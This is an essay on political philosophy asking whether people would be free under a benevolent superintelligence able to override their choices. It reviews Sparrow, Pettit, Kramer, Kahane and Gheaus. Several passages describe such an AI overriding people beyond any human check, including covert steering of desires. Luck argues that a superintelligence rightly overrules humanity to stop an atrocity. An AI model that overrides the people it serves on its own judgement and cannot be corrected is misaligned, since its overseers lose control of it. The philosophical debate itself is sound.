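# Freedom and consent under a benevolent superintelligence that can override human choices

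## The situation: a guardian that could overrule any choice

The benevolent superintelligence considered here is an artificial intellect far more capable than people. It wishes them well and usually leaves them alone, but it could prevent or reverse anything they decide to do. Political philosophers ask whether people living alongside it would be free, and whether they could validly agree to live that way. Philosophers have argued for centuries about kind masters and mild empires. *Friendly AI will still be our master* (Robert Sparrow, 2023) began the present debate about machine masters by arguing that even a friendly superintelligence would leave people unfree.

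Suppose an experienced sailor with no dependants wants to cross the Southern Ocean alone in a small boat. She knows that people die doing this. A superintelligence, here called the guardian, estimates her chance of drowning at about one in ten and tells her so. It could stop her by locking the harbour, disabling the boat, or finding the one argument that would change her mind, but it does none of these things and she sails.

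She seems to have sailed because she wanted to, but also because the guardian let her. The same is true of everyone else who leaves a harbour, marries or takes up smoking.

The case rests on four assumptions about the guardian. It is superintelligent, which Sparrow, following the philosopher Nick Bostrom, takes to mean that it greatly outperforms people in virtually every field they care about. It is sincerely benevolent, with no hidden aim or plan to turn on anyone later. Nobody can defeat it, switch it off or vote it out, and it seldom intervenes.

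These assumptions remove the easy complaints. The sailor cannot call the guardian a fool, since it estimates her chances better than she does, and she cannot accuse it of bad faith or of pestering her. Any grievance she still has must be about the relationship itself. The harshest of the four assumptions, that nobody can defeat the guardian, is a premise rather than a finding. Sparrow calls it "an article of faith" among writers on superintelligence that such an AI could thwart human attempts to limit its power.

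### Why good motives do not settle the matter

Most people who worry about superintelligence worry about its motives. They call the task of keeping it well disposed towards humanity the Friendly AI problem, or value alignment. Sparrow calls it the "how do we ensure that AI does not eat us" problem. If engineers solve it, the guardian will have good motives, but it will still have as much power over the sailor as before.

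The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Republicanism* distinguishes making a human master a better person from making him less of a master, by curbing his power or his subjects' dependence on him. Solving the Friendly AI problem would produce a very good master, but it would not settle whether anyone should mind having one.

Morgan Luck's *Freedom, AI and God* (2024) uses an analogy to explain why such a favourable case deserves attention. People board planes although a crash would kill everyone, because they expect to arrive safely and know roughly how rare crashes are. If the best possible outcome of a flight were a hijacking, with the passengers walking free after several traumatic days, nobody would need crash statistics to refuse it. Likewise, if the best that superintelligence could bring is life as the guardian's ward, and that life is bad, we can decide against building one without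 knowing the odds of disaster. If that life is good, the odds matter again. Luck concedes in a note that this reasoning holds only if the other options are no worse. Someone escaping a flood, for example, might take the hijacked plane.

### Pets

The image of people as a machine's pets runs through this debate, and it came from Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of artificial intelligence. *Shaky, the first electronic person* (Darrach, 1970), an article in *Life* magazine, described a wheeled robot at the Stanford Research Institute that could find a ramp and push a block off a platform. Minsky expected a machine with the general intelligence of an average person within three to eight years. He and his colleagues also worried that a computer in charge of a nation's economy or nuclear defences might come to rate its own efficiency above its ethical obligations. Minsky said that people might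 never regain control and would survive at the machines' "sufferance", adding, "If we're lucky, they might decide to keep us as pets."

Minsky meant the remark as a warning. He was imagining computers that had escaped human control, and people would be lucky to survive at all. He also told Darrach that nobody had a guarantee that machines would consider human interests, and that providing one would be hard. The guardian comes with that guarantee, so the sailor's situation is somewhat different. But Minsky's word "sufferance" still applies, because the sailor, however safe, lives by the guardian's permission.

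Forty-five years later, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak welcomed much the same prospect. *Apple's co-founder* (Snyder, 2015) reports that he told a technology conference in Austin that the thought of AIs in charge had once scared him but now comforted him. He reasoned that machines that clever would know they had to preserve nature, including humans, and would remember who made them. He thought all this was hundreds of years away. *Robots will make us into their pets, warns Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak* (Griffin, 2015) quotes him as saying that people want "to be the family pet and be taken care of all the time". He joked that he had started feeding his own dog steak and chicken every night, treating it as he would want to be treated. At about the same time, Elon Musk had used a nearly identical image, "pet Labradors", as a warning.

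Wozniak's reasons are all reasons to expect that the machines will treat us well, as the owner who feeds his dog steak does. But the dog has no say in what it eats, and it eats well only as long as its owner chooses to keep feeding it that way. Wozniak and Sparrow could agree on every prediction about how kindly the machines will behave and still disagree about whether to welcome them.

The comparison with pets also overstates the guardian's control. Owners fence, breed and neuter their animals, and few would let a dog swim out to sea. The sailor has far more freedom than that, and unlike a dog, she can understand the arrangement and accept or refuse it.

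### The Culture

In *A few notes on The Culture*, the novelist Iain M. Banks describes a fictional civilisation, the Culture, whose people live comfortably among such beings. Its roughly thirty trillion inhabitants, human and machine, live mostly in ships and vast artificial habitats, where nothing is scarce and nobody needs to work. Superintelligent AIs called Minds run the starships and often the habitats too. A Mind is to its ship roughly what a brain is to a body. The Culture has manners instead of laws, and people enforce them by not inviting offenders to parties and by publishing sarcastic articles about them. Anyone may propose a referendum on anything, and every citizen has one vote, although a machine usually carries out the result. Votes count for less on a starship, where even the most arrogant ships "at least pretend to listen" when their guests suggest a detour to watch a supernova.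 Banks writes that nothing is compulsory and that people who dislike the Culture may leave, subject to conditions. The ships do not need their passengers, though, and he describes the status of the humans and drones (independent machines of roughly human intelligence) aboard as "somewhere between passengers, pets and parasites".

Banks's Culture stories are useful because he thought about the awkward cases, including what the Culture does with people whose wishes it will not grant. They are not evidence that a real guardian would behave well, because he invented the Minds and could make them as decent as he liked.

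### Forbidding, undoing and steering

To override a choice is to prevent, reverse or replace it. The guardian could do this to the sailor in three quite different ways.

The guardian could forbid the voyage beforehand by keeping the harbour gate shut, and the sailor would know who had shut it. The Culture treats murderers somewhat like this. It offers a murderer treatment and assigns a "slap-drone", a machine that follows the offender for life to prevent a second murder, so the rule that nothing is compulsory has at least one exception. But someone could approve of the slap-drone and still want the harbour open, because the drone protects other people, while the sailor endangers only herself.

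The guardian could instead let her go and undo any harm. If she capsizes in a storm, it lifts her out of the water, and if she drowns, it brings her back. Banks defines murder in the Culture as "irretrievable brain-death", which implies that his characters can recover from lesser kinds. Undoing the harm seems much gentler than a locked gate, because she gets her voyage. Whether it overrides her choice depends on what she chose. If she would have radioed for help, the rescue gives her what she wants. But if she wanted to do something that could kill her, with no chance of rescue, the guardian has replaced her voyage with a safer one that looks the same to her. Telling her that rescue is certain would stop her from taking the risk she wanted to take, but not telling her would leave her mistaken about what she is doing.

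Steering begins years earlier, when the guardian arranges her life so that she never wants to sail. It might do this through a different book at fourteen, a job inland, or a friend who climbs mountains. Banks imagines something close to this for the Culture's megalomaniacs, who tend to end up in elaborate games, some of them virtual worlds so absorbing that players can forget anything else exists. But the megalomaniacs still have their craving. The games are a substitute for it, and Banks allows that some people turn them down. The steered woman can't make that choice because the idea of sailing never occurs to her.

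The assumption that the guardian seldom intervenes has to cover steering as well as locked gates and rescues. Otherwise, a guardian that steered everybody but never locked a gate or rescued anyone would count as completely hands-off. Steering is also the method that people are least able to notice.

### Four meanings of "free"

When people disagree about whether the sailor is free, they may simply be using the word differently.

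Some mean free will in the metaphysical sense, which concerns whether her decision was really up to her or followed inevitably from earlier causes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Positive and Negative Liberty* (2003) treats that as a separate subject from political liberty. If physics settled her choice to sail, it would have done so even on a planet with no guardian. Predicting that she will sail does not make her sail either, though a guardian that could predict her every move might revive the old theological puzzle about whether an all-knowing God leaves room for free will. Nor would free will be enough to give her control over the guardian. Luck makes the parallel point about God, arguing that free will is a necessary part of the control that matters politically, but only a part.

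Autonomy means governing one's life by one's own values and decisions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) contrasts this with acting on motives produced by manipulation or other distorting forces. The sailor has autonomy if her wish to cross the ocean grew out of her own life and she has thought it over. Steering by the guardian threatens her autonomy, even if it steered her towards the sea. She could also lack autonomy without anyone causing it, like the driver in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy who is free to take any road but chooses each turn because of a craving for cigarettes.

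Isaiah Berlin used the term "negative liberty" for freedom as the absence of interference. On this view, her freedom depends only on whether other agents stand in her way. None did, so she was free to sail. Defenders of the view usually add that a free person can do whatever she *might* want, not only what she does want, since otherwise a slave could become free by learning to be content. On this version, a locked harbour limits the freedom even of a woman who has never thought of sailing. But the view gives much less reason to object to a guardian that removes her wish to sail and leaves the harbour open.

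Freedom as non-domination depends on who *could* stand in the sailor's way. Philosophers call this the republican view, after a tradition about self-government. Its leading defender, Philip Pettit, describes freedom in *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society* (2024) as "not being subject to the will of another, even a benevolent other". Luck recounts Pettit's example of a bridled horse whose rider lets it go wherever it pleases. The horse picks the path, but it still has a rider who could steer it. By this standard the sailor was unfree as she cleared the harbour, and would have been just as unfree if she had stayed at home.

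Some philosophers doubt that domination is a separate kind of unfreedom. They think that living under someone's unchecked power reduces freedom only because it makes interference more likely. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy leaves the dispute open. Domination and likely interference are hard to separate in human cases, because a person with unchecked power over others will probably use it eventually. The guardian, however, will almost never interfere. The sailor therefore has about as much freedom as anyone could want if only interference matters, but very little if domination is what makes people unfree.

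## Whether a power that is never used makes people unfree

Republicans usually argue from the case of a kind slave-master who lets her slave do whatever he wants for his whole life. If freedom were only the absence of interference, this slave would be free, and few people can believe that. Pettit recounts in *Domination and Subordination* (2026) that the Romans already treated the slave's dependence on the will of his *dominus*, or master, as the model of unfreedom, however much latitude the master gave him.

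The guardian also gives the sailor a great deal of latitude. Whether she is in the slave's position depends on what is wrong with having a master who never interferes.

### Pettit's definition of domination

In *Republicanism* (1997), Pettit wrote that one person dominates another to the extent that the first has the capacity to interfere, on an arbitrary basis, in certain choices that the second is in a position to make.

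On Pettit's account, people interfere with a choice when they remove an option, replace it with a different one (typically by attaching a penalty), misrepresent it, or credibly threaten to do one of these things. So the guardian would interfere if it disabled the sailor's boat, or if it let her believe she was risking her life while it stood ready to rescue her. It would not interfere by giving her honest reasons to stay at home.

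Pettit cares most about the basic liberties, such as managing one's own affairs, speaking, associating with others and moving house. An employer who can sack a worker for her political opinions has power over one of these liberties, while the guardian has power over all of them.

The word "arbitrary" has caused more trouble. Pettit wrote in 1997 that power is arbitrary when its holder can use it at pleasure and nothing forces the holder to track the interests of the people affected, as those people judge them. The guardian's power is arbitrary in this sense even though it thinks constantly about the sailor's interests, because nothing forces it to do so and it goes by its own judgement of what those interests are. Pettit later wrote of "uncontrolled" interference instead, as Simpson (2017) notes in *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom*. The newer word makes it clearer that he objects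 to the powerful holding a power that the people under it do not control, and is not accusing them of being capricious or unjust.

Simpson illustrates control with a man who wants to drink less. He gives a friend the key to his alcohol cabinet and makes her promise to return it no sooner than 24 hours after he asks. When he asks and she makes him wait, she interferes with him but does not dominate him, because she is acting on his terms. If she kept the key because she had decided for herself that he drinks too much, she would dominate him, even if she meant well.

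The sailor could try to put the guardian in the friend's position by asking it to stop her if she ever sets out in midwinter, and otherwise to leave her alone. The guardian would agree, but it would keep its word only because it is honest. The drinker can always call a locksmith, whereas the sailor could do nothing if the guardian changed its mind. By Pettit's standard, their agreement would leave her as dominated as before.

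### Sparrow's argument, step by step

Sparrow took this theory of freedom and applied it to superintelligence. His argument has five steps:

1. People who can do as they wish only while someone more powerful permits it are not free.
2. Power over people is compatible with their freedom only if they can contest it effectively, and stop it when they are not convinced.
3. People could not stop a superintelligence that did not want them to.
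4. Therefore a superintelligence would make people unfree, however friendly it was.
5. If AI research might really lead to superintelligence, people who care about freedom have a strong reason to halt that research.

Sparrow sums up the demand for contestation by saying that power must be "hostage to reason". Rulers must listen to citizens and justify their actions in terms that citizens accept. Citizens who remain unconvinced must also be able to check their rulers, in the last resort by overthrowing them. After locking the harbour, the guardian could listen carefully to the sailor, explain itself for as long as she liked, and open the gate if she made a good point. But if she remained unpersuaded, the gate would stay shut until the guardian chose to open it.

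Sparrow considers an AI that works more like a civil servant, asking people what they want, listening to their deliberations and carrying out the result. He finds some merit in this idea, because an AI can certainly find efficient means to ends that people have chosen. But he replies that a servant nobody can dismiss serves only as long as it is willing to. He says much the same of an AI that will never turn unfriendly, though he admits that this case strains republican intuitions. He treats an AI that *could not* want to do harm as a separate matter.

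Sparrow's step from unfreedom to halting research is less secure. He allows that people might sometimes be wise to become an AI's pets, and says only that the benefits would have to be "spectacular indeed". Writers on superintelligence promise spectacular benefits. A parent whose child has a disease that only a superintelligence could cure may think the cure worth the loss of freedom, and defining domination won't show that she is wrong. Luck replies that being dominated by a friendly superintelligence might not be so bad. Sparrow's conclusion also depends on whether superintelligence is coming, and he has no settled opinion on that.

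### The eyeball test

Pettit's "eyeball test" is a rough way to tell whether people have enough protection from one another. Free people can look others in the eye without having good reason to fear their power to interfere or to defer to them because of it. The test concerns reasons rather than feelings, so a timid person who fears a harmless neighbour can still pass, and a slave too brave to fear his master still fails.

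Sparrow thinks that people living with a superintelligence would fail Pettit's "eyeball test", under which free people can look others in the eye without fear or deference. The superintelligence would probably have no eyes, and looking into its security cameras would not reassure anyone. He expects people to pander to it, as dogs and cats do to their owners, to reduce the chance that it turns against them.

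That prediction fits an AI whose friendliness is in doubt better than the guardian. A sailor who knows that the guardian is sincerely benevolent has nothing to fear from it and nothing to gain by flattering it. But she still has reason to defer to it in subtler ways, because it occasionally stops people for their own good, and whether she can sail depends on its opinion of her plan. She might buy a larger boat than she wants, or put off the voyage after a bad winter in case sailing now would look reckless. She would then be arranging her life to win someone else's approval, even though she wouldn't be grovelling.

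If the guardian never stopped anyone, and she knew it, even that reason would disappear. She could look into its camera calmly, although she would have no protection from it. *Preserving Republican Freedom* (Lovett and Pettit, 2019) describes the eyeball test as a way to tell whether someone has enough protection from an agent already known to have the power to interfere. The test works well for ordinary masters, whose goodwill might run out, but badly for the guardian, because perfect trustworthiness gives people the same peace of mind as protection does.

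### The rival view: counting what people can do

Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer hold that power reduces freedom only as far as it makes interference probable. Kramer (2010), in *Freedom and the Rule of Law*, says that a person is free to do something if and only if she is able to do it. She is unfree to do it if she would be able to were it not for other people's actions or dispositions. Because dispositions count, the sailor is unfree to sail if the guardian would stop her whenever she tried to leave, even if she never tries, but she is free to sail if it could stop her and is not disposed to.

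Kramer can also explain why the slave of an ordinary master lacks freedom. He measures a person's overall freedom by adding up the sets of options the person could exercise together, at once or in sequence. If the master would lock the slave up for insulting him, the slave can insult him today or walk to market tomorrow, but he can't do both. A master's power removes many such combinations, even on days when he does nothing. In *How are Power and Unfreedom Related?*, Carter (2008) explains that he and Kramer were disputing what republicans mean by freedom, not republican politics. Both can agree with republicans that unchecked power is dangerous and that the law should curb it.

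Kramer disagrees with Pettit about people who have power and will not use it. He imagines a recluse who is strong enough to exploit everyone around him but firmly unwilling to do so. The neighbours do not adjust their behaviour to the recluse's wishes, because he has none that concern them. Kramer concludes that the recluse's strength hardly reduces anyone's freedom, and that republicans distort the situation when they say he has severely curtailed his neighbours' freedom.

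Like the recluse, the guardian is very unlikely to interfere. But it takes an interest in people and sometimes stops them, so Kramer would say they lose some freedom under it. How much they lose depends on what it is disposed to block.

### Ten life plans

Suppose a woman has ten plans for her life, one of which is to sail the Southern Ocean. She could live under a guardian that is certain to block the voyage but will leave the other nine plans alone. Or she could live in a society without a guardian, where each plan has a 0.2 probability of being blocked by other people. Assume that the plans are compatible, and that whether one is blocked doesn't affect the chances of the others.

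| | With the guardian | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Expected number of open plans | 9 | 8 |
| Expected number of combinations she could carry out | 512 | about 357 |
| Chance that she can sail | 0 | 0.8 |
| Plans over which someone has uncontrolled power | 10 | depends on who does the blocking |

Without the guardian, the expected number of open plans is 10 × 0.8, or 8, compared with nine with the guardian. The difference is larger if we count combinations of plans, using a simplified version of Kramer's method. With the guardian, she can carry out any selection of the nine open plans, including none, which gives 2⁹ = 512 possibilities. Without the guardian, the expected number is 1.8¹⁰, or about 357. The figures without the guardian are averages, and she has roughly a 38 per cent chance of finding at least nine plans open in that society.

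The guardian's lead also depends on assuming that other people's obstacles are independent. If her neighbours instead either block everything, with probability 0.2, or block nothing, the expected number of open plans is still 8, but the expected number of combinations rises to about 819, well above the guardian's 512.

On Pettit's test, the guardian dominates her in all ten plans, including the nine it will never interfere with. Pettit need not prefer the other society, however. If her father can forbid her to study, or an official can refuse her a licence on a whim, they dominate her as well. If another student took the last place on the course, nobody dominated her. *Digital Domination* (Hamilton 2025) gives the example of a passenger who unknowingly takes someone else's favourite seat on the Metro, which spoils that person's plans without any injustice. Kramer counts accidental obstacles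 as sources of unfreedom too, since they prevent people from doing things just as deliberate ones do. So a republican and a negative-liberty theorist would disagree even about how much unfreedom the 0.2 represents.

By counting her open plans, the woman can learn what she can expect to be able to do, which is most of what people want to know when they make plans. But the count doesn't show who decides which plans stay open. Suppose the guardian reconsiders and blocks six plans instead of one. Her total falls from nine to four, and she cannot reverse the decision. Kramer would count the loss once it became likely, while Pettit would have objected from the start that the decision was never hers.

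But Pettit's test would not help the woman choose between a guardian that blocked one plan and a guardian that blocked nine. Republicans do recognise degrees of domination. The factors Simpson lists are the range of choices exposed to someone's power, how easily that person can interfere, and how important the choices are. Likelihood of interference is not among them, so on this measure the guardian dominates her to the maximum degree, however gently it behaves. Lovett and Pettit concede that a kind master's slave may be better off than a cruel master's, but they deny that he is any freer.

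Neither method alone accounts for how much each plan matters to her, either. If she has wanted to sail since childhood and thought of the other nine plans in one afternoon, the extra plan the guardian leaves open does little to make up for losing the voyage.

### If any group could overpower anyone

Pettit defines domination by a capacity to interfere, and many people have that capacity but never use it. Dorothea Gädeke raises this problem in *Does a Mugger Dominate?* If everyone who could rob a stranger in a park dominates that stranger, domination is too common to pick out anything like slavery. If only those who actually rob people count, domination requires actual interference, and the capacity alone is not enough.

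Simpson uses groups to make a more general objection. He imagines three masters, any two of whom could together interfere with a slave, though none could alone. If one is eager to interfere and the other two refuse, the slave is plainly at their mercy, because he depends on each of those two continuing to refuse. If the eager master becomes benevolent as well, two masters would have to change their minds to endanger the slave, instead of one. But he still depends on the masters' goodwill and still does well to keep on their good side. Simpson argues that if the masters dominate him in the first case, they also dominate him in the second.

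He offers a parallel from rural India. A strong young Dalit, a member of the castes once called untouchable, draws water from a well that upper-caste villagers also use. He could fight off any one attacker but not several. Suppose every villager has sincerely rejected the caste system and none would hurt him. Only their moral convictions hold them back, and Pettit does not accept a master's moral convictions as a safeguard for the slave. By the same reasoning, the villagers dominate the young man. Since some group could overpower anyone in society, it follows that nobody can have republican freedom, not even kings and generals.

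Pettit cannot easily reply that unorganised groups have no real power, because he relies on citizens' ability to resist their government together and needs them to have that ability before they organise. Simpson compares it to the power of holidaymakers on a beach to rescue a swimmer by forming a human chain, which they have before anyone links arms. But if unorganised citizens have the power to control a state, they also have the power to crush any one citizen.

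Kramer raises a related objection, that officials could always band together to remove any opportunity a person has, if necessary by killing the person. In *The Impossibility of "Freedom as Independence"*, Carter and Shnayderman (2019) reject a similar theory, on which the mere possibility of a constraint makes people unfree.

Lovett and Pettit answer that most groups which could attack someone cannot yet do so. They imagine a woman who jogs through a park every evening, past the homes of many people. Any two of these people are strong enough to overpower her. But even if two of them both wanted to, they could not act together unless each knew that the other wanted to, each knew that this was known, and both could see a way to do it, such as a place to meet. In a healthy society, sounding out a neighbour about an assault is risky. The two might therefore come to dominate her, but they do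 not dominate her now.

Some groups satisfy these conditions. Lovett and Pettit describe a Black customer entering a café in the American South in the early twentieth century. The other customers are all white, and each knows that if one of them tells him to leave, the rest will back that person up. They dominate him even if they let him drink his coffee in peace. Citizens in a working democracy can have a similar shared understanding that they will resist a government that breaks the rules. Lovett and Pettit think this gives the citizens control of the state but not of the jogger.

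Their reply works for the jogger, but it is less convincing for Simpson's three masters, who could easily find out one another's wishes. Lovett and Pettit accept that the slave may have good reason to fear such masters, but they attribute this to the probability that the masters will soon be able to interfere, not to domination. Simpson replied in *Freedom and Trust* (2019). In *Freedom and its unavoidable trade-off* (2023), Moen concludes that republican freedom might be possible, but that republicans are too vague about how much protection it requires for anyone to be sure.

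### Whether the guardian is like such a group

Unlike the strangers in the park, the guardian is a single agent, so it doesn't need to sound anyone out. It knows what it can do and always has a way of doing it. Lovett and Pettit add that a team has at most an "episodic" will, which covers the few situations where its members' aims happen to converge, while a master has an enduring will that covers nearly everything the slave might choose. The guardian's will is like the master's. Pettit now distinguishes what is possible *for* an existing agent from the possibility *that* such an agent might appear. Locking the harbour tonight is possible for the guardian, whereas it is only possible that the other sailors might one day combine to do so.

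Hamilton reports an argument by Jacob Sparks and Athmeya Jayaram that algorithms cannot dominate anyone because they have no wills or intentions. This is plausible for a formula that scores loan applications. But Pettit counts any system as an agent if it reliably pursues goals across varied circumstances, guided by its picture of the world, and the guardian easily qualifies.

So if Lovett and Pettit are right, their answer to Simpson's charge covers ordinary neighbours but not the guardian. The case for the guardian, whose virtue is beyond question, is much stronger if Simpson is right. He concludes that freedom must be compatible with relying on other people's virtue, since nobody can avoid relying on it.

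Even then, the guardian differs from the villagers at the well because no alliance of people could threaten it. Simpson quotes Hobbes's remark that the weakest person can kill the strongest by joining forces with others. Human beings are therefore all vulnerable to one another, and the villagers have reasons of self-interest as well as moral ones for keeping the peace. The guardian has no such self-interested reason, so the sailor depends on its goodness alone.

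### Inferiority instead of unfreedom

Niko Kolodny thinks republicans have misdescribed their objection to masters. As Pettit sets out Kolodny's view, people have a claim against being ranked beneath another person in a social hierarchy, and this inferiority explains the wrong of slavery better than exposure to someone's will does. Simpson is sympathetic, arguing that a slave who knows his master will never interfere has no need to be obsequious, but their relationship is still corrupt because one is subordinate to the other.

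Much of what Sparrow says fits this complaint. The word "pet" describes a low status, and he writes that people cannot relate to a superintelligence as equals because they will not be its equals. They would still not be its equals if they had a reliable off switch.

Kolodny's own theory may not apply to the guardian, however. He holds that inferiority is a relation between individual natural persons, and that it would be "a kind of category mistake" to rank a citizen below a collective body such as the state. The guardian is not a natural person either. The theory could arguably be extended, since a guardian that chats with the sailor and outdoes her at everything might make her feel inferior in a way that a tax office does not, though people who lose to a chess program seldom feel demeaned.

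On Kolodny's account, having less power does not by itself make someone inferior. The stronger party must also exercise or endorse its power, or the weaker party must submit to it, for example by feeling grateful that the stronger party has held back. A sailor therefore accepts a lower place if she thanks the guardian for letting her go, but not if she simply leaves.

Pettit thinks this makes inferiority too easy to cure. His example is Ibsen's *A Doll's House*, where law and custom give Torvald power over his wife, Nora. If inferiority were the whole problem, Pettit argues, it would be enough for Torvald to be entirely well disposed towards Nora, and perhaps even to regret his power. The guardian could likewise take no pride in its position and ask for no thanks. That might answer the complaint about rank, but the complaint about power would remain, because the guardian could still lock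 the harbour.

### Frankfurt's intervener

Some people will feel that choices made under a guardian are not really the chooser's own. Harry Frankfurt's 1969 paper *Alternate Possibilities and Moral Responsibility* gives a reason to doubt this. Frankfurt argued against the principle that people are morally responsible for what they have done only if they could have done otherwise. He imagined that a man called Black wants another man, Jones, to do something. Black can make Jones do it but prefers not to intervene unnecessarily, so he waits until Jones is about to decide and will step in only if Jones is going to decide against it. Jones decides, for his own reasons, to do what Black wants, and Black does nothing. Jones could not have done otherwise, yet Frankfurt concludes that he is fully responsible, because Black played no part in what happened.

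The sailor had more room than Jones, because the guardian would have let her go or stay. A closer match to Jones is a second woman, whom the guardian has decided to keep ashore. It will lock the harbour if she is about to choose to sail. She thinks about the cold and her bad knee, and chooses to stay at home. The decision seems to be her own, because the guardian has not steered her and she could explain her choice completely without mentioning the guardian.

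Critics such as Robert Kane and David Widerker ask how Black knows when to intervene. If some earlier sign guarantees what Jones will decide, then anyone who thinks responsibility requires an open future will deny that Jones is responsible. If nothing guarantees it, Jones can still decide otherwise before Black intervenes. Better prediction would not solve this problem for the guardian.

Even if Frankfurt is right, the second woman was not free to sail. Kramer would say she was unfree because the guardian was disposed to stop her, and Pettit would say she was unfree because the guardian had uncontrolled power to stop her. Frankfurt was asking whether people are responsible for what they did, which depends on how they came to do it. Political freedom also concerns what they could have done instead and who had the power to prevent it. The kind master's slave may likewise deserve full credit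 for a poem or full blame for a theft without being free.

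## Whether better judgement gives a right to overrule

Even if the guardian's power makes the sailor unfree, the guardian might still be right to keep her ashore. Parents have similar power over small children, and hardly anyone wants to take it away. The guardian understands the ocean and the boat better than the sailor does, and it wants her to live. If better judgement can ever entitle anyone to overrule an adult for her own good, the guardian is entitled to overrule the sailor.

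Luck accepts most of Sparrow's argument, including the claim that a friendly superintelligence would dominate people. But he doubts that people should want to escape domination altogether, and he compares the machine with God to explain why.

### The same argument about God

Sparrow's argument starts from the premise that people should want to be free. Applied to God instead of the machine, the argument implies that people should not want God to exist. Many people, including many atheists, think God's existence would be a good thing. They must either reject a premise or find a difference between God and the machine.

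Luck looks for that difference in Sparrow's own reasons. He uses the philosopher Richard Swinburne's minimal conception of God as all-powerful, all-knowing and perfectly free. In this conception, God is also perfectly good, because he knows which action is best and no irrational impulse keeps him from doing it. Luck's argument requires only a God with at least as much power, knowledge and goodness as the machine, and this God might never have intervened in the world.

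Sparrow's main complaints about the machine also apply to this God. God's goodness gives people no control over what God does. Nobody could overthrow God, even if God consulted everyone before sending a flood, and nobody could face God as an equal.

Sparrow also considers a machine engineered so that it cannot want to harm people. He doubts that anything with such limits on its desires would be an agent, or genuinely intelligent. Luck replies that most people are incapable of wanting to torture a child for fun, and they are still agents. A friendly machine might have to lack many more desires. But Swinburne's God lacks every immoral and irrational desire, and believers do not usually deny that God is an agent.

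So all of Sparrow's reasons also apply to God. Luck adds that Pettit once wondered whether only "god-like creatures, machine-like creatures, or whatever" could sustain the republic he recommended. Luck takes this as a sign that Pettit's instincts about such rulers may differ from Sparrow's, though he allows that the remark may be rhetorical. The remark is weak evidence of a difference, because officials whom citizens can dismiss are very different from a ruler whom nobody can dismiss, even if all of them are incorruptible.

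Koutsakis and Giannakaki (2024), in *There is no “AI” in “Freedom” or in “God”*, call Luck's approach highly problematic if people understand how the superintelligence works, and even more so if they do not. Swinburne's God is good by definition, but real engineers would have to worry about whether the machine they had built was good. This difference does not undermine the comparison, because the guardian's goodness is an assumption here.

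### Two futures

After finding no difference, Luck rejects the premise that people should want to be free, at least if that means completely free. He imagines two futures. In both, people use a superintelligence to transform themselves, become decadent, and begin to fear losing their luxuries. They decide to attack every alien civilisation that has or is close to having a superintelligence. In the first future, their own machine cannot act against human interests, and humanity eventually destroys or dominates all other sentient life. In the second, the machine can, and it prevents the attack.

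The second machine dominates people, yet the second future is obviously better, even if it is worse for the interests humanity has at the time. Luck concludes that people should want a superintelligence that never acts against their interests *for the wrong reasons*. They should want optimal freedom rather than maximal freedom. Optimal freedom is as much freedom as they can have under a power that interferes only when interfering is right.

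On this view, the guardian would still have to weigh the harm it could prevent against the freedom it would take away. Luck thinks it would be wrong to stop a parent who scolds a child slightly too harshly, but right to stop one who burns a child with a cigarette.

The war against the aliens is a good reason to want someone who can stop humanity from killing others, but it doesn't settle whether anyone should stop a woman who is risking only her own life. Luck's principle covers both cases, since the "right reasons" for interfering might include her own good. Someone could agree with him about the war and still want the guardian to leave the harbour open.

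Luck also suggests that terrorists ought to be dominated if nothing else will stop an atrocity. Republicans can reply that a state under its citizens' control may arrest terrorists without dominating them. This reply doesn't work for the war, because all of humanity supports it and no dissenting citizens remain to control whatever power would stop it. Luck has therefore found a case where only a power beyond human control would help, but such cases are rare, and the guardian's power also covers everyday life.

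Luck hopes he would not begrudge a superintelligence's existence if it were the right kind of master, but he is not confident that it would be.

### Wanting God not to exist

Some people want God not to exist. The atheist philosopher Thomas Nagel wrote "I hope there is no God!", and Kahane (2011) argued in *Should We Want God to Exist?* that this attitude is coherent and might be correct. In *Is Anti-Theism Incoherent?*, Kahane lists some drawbacks of living under God. Nobody could have full privacy from an all-knowing being. People could never be genuinely independent or have full moral equality, because they would be subordinates with a part to play in God's plan. God would do nothing wrong in imposing these drawbacks, since they follow from God's nature.

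The guardian would impose similar costs, and on Kahane's approach someone could object to them without accusing it of wrongdoing. Luck and Kahane also need not disagree. *The Axiology of Theism*, in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, explains that a person can consistently think God's existence would be bad for her in some respects but good overall. Likewise, the guardian might improve the world and still make the sailor's life worse.

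The sailor may be the sort of person Kahane had in mind. *Should We Want God Not to Exist?* (Luck and Ellerby, 2012) quotes his suggestion that a striving for independence, privacy and solitude might be so central to someone's identity that God's existence would rob her life of meaning. If the sailor goes to sea to be somewhere nobody is looking after her, the guardian ruins the voyage just by being there.

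Klaas Kraay and Chris Dragos argue that perfect goodness rules out this kind of complaint. God would permit an evil only to secure a greater good or prevent a worse evil, they reason, so the drawbacks of God's existence must always be outweighed. Kahane replies that God's goodness could show, at most, that a world with God and people is better than a world with God and no people, which doesn't establish that people are better off with God than without.

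It is easy to make the same mistake about the guardian. Because it is good, people can expect it to do the best it can given that it exists, but they cannot infer from its goodness that they should have built it.

Unlike God, who cannot help being all-knowing, the guardian could presumably stop watching the Southern Ocean. If it keeps watching, it has decided that the benefits are worth the sailor's loss of solitude. She can object to that decision, whereas Kahane's anti-theists can object only to a fact about God's nature.

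Luck and Ellerby add that people may sometimes hope for what they believe would be worse. In their example, Jim believes his sick sister needs an expensive drug and is ready to buy it, but he hopes she recovers without it. In the same way, someone could hope that humanity never needs a guardian and still vote to build one. Luck and Ellerby think people can ignore the odds when they hope in a way they should not when they act.

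### Children and their parents

Luck's everyday example of rightful domination is parenting. He relies on *Child-rearing With Minimal Domination*, where Gheaus (2020) argues that removing all domination from child-rearing would harm children. Small children cannot control the power adults have over them, so Gheaus asks whether that power serves their interests. Parents dominate children because they could use some of their power against the children's interests and get away with it. For example, they can often refuse a vaccination or dismiss a nanny the child loves.

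Gheaus wants to take away many of these powers, but not all. Parents make too many decisions in a day to justify each one. Families also have to compromise over meals and outings, and a small child can't yet agree to a compromise, so the parent sometimes has to decide. Constant supervision would prevent some abuses of this discretion, but it would also destroy the intimacy that children need. Gheaus thinks they need affectionate human beings "rather than robots" to look after them.

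What remains is a regrettable side effect of good care, and Gheaus wants to minimise it. She objects most to parents' monopoly on care. She proposes compulsory day care, or secular godparents whom the parents could not send away, so that a child whose parents failed her could turn to another adult. She also thinks children should make more of their own decisions as they grow older.

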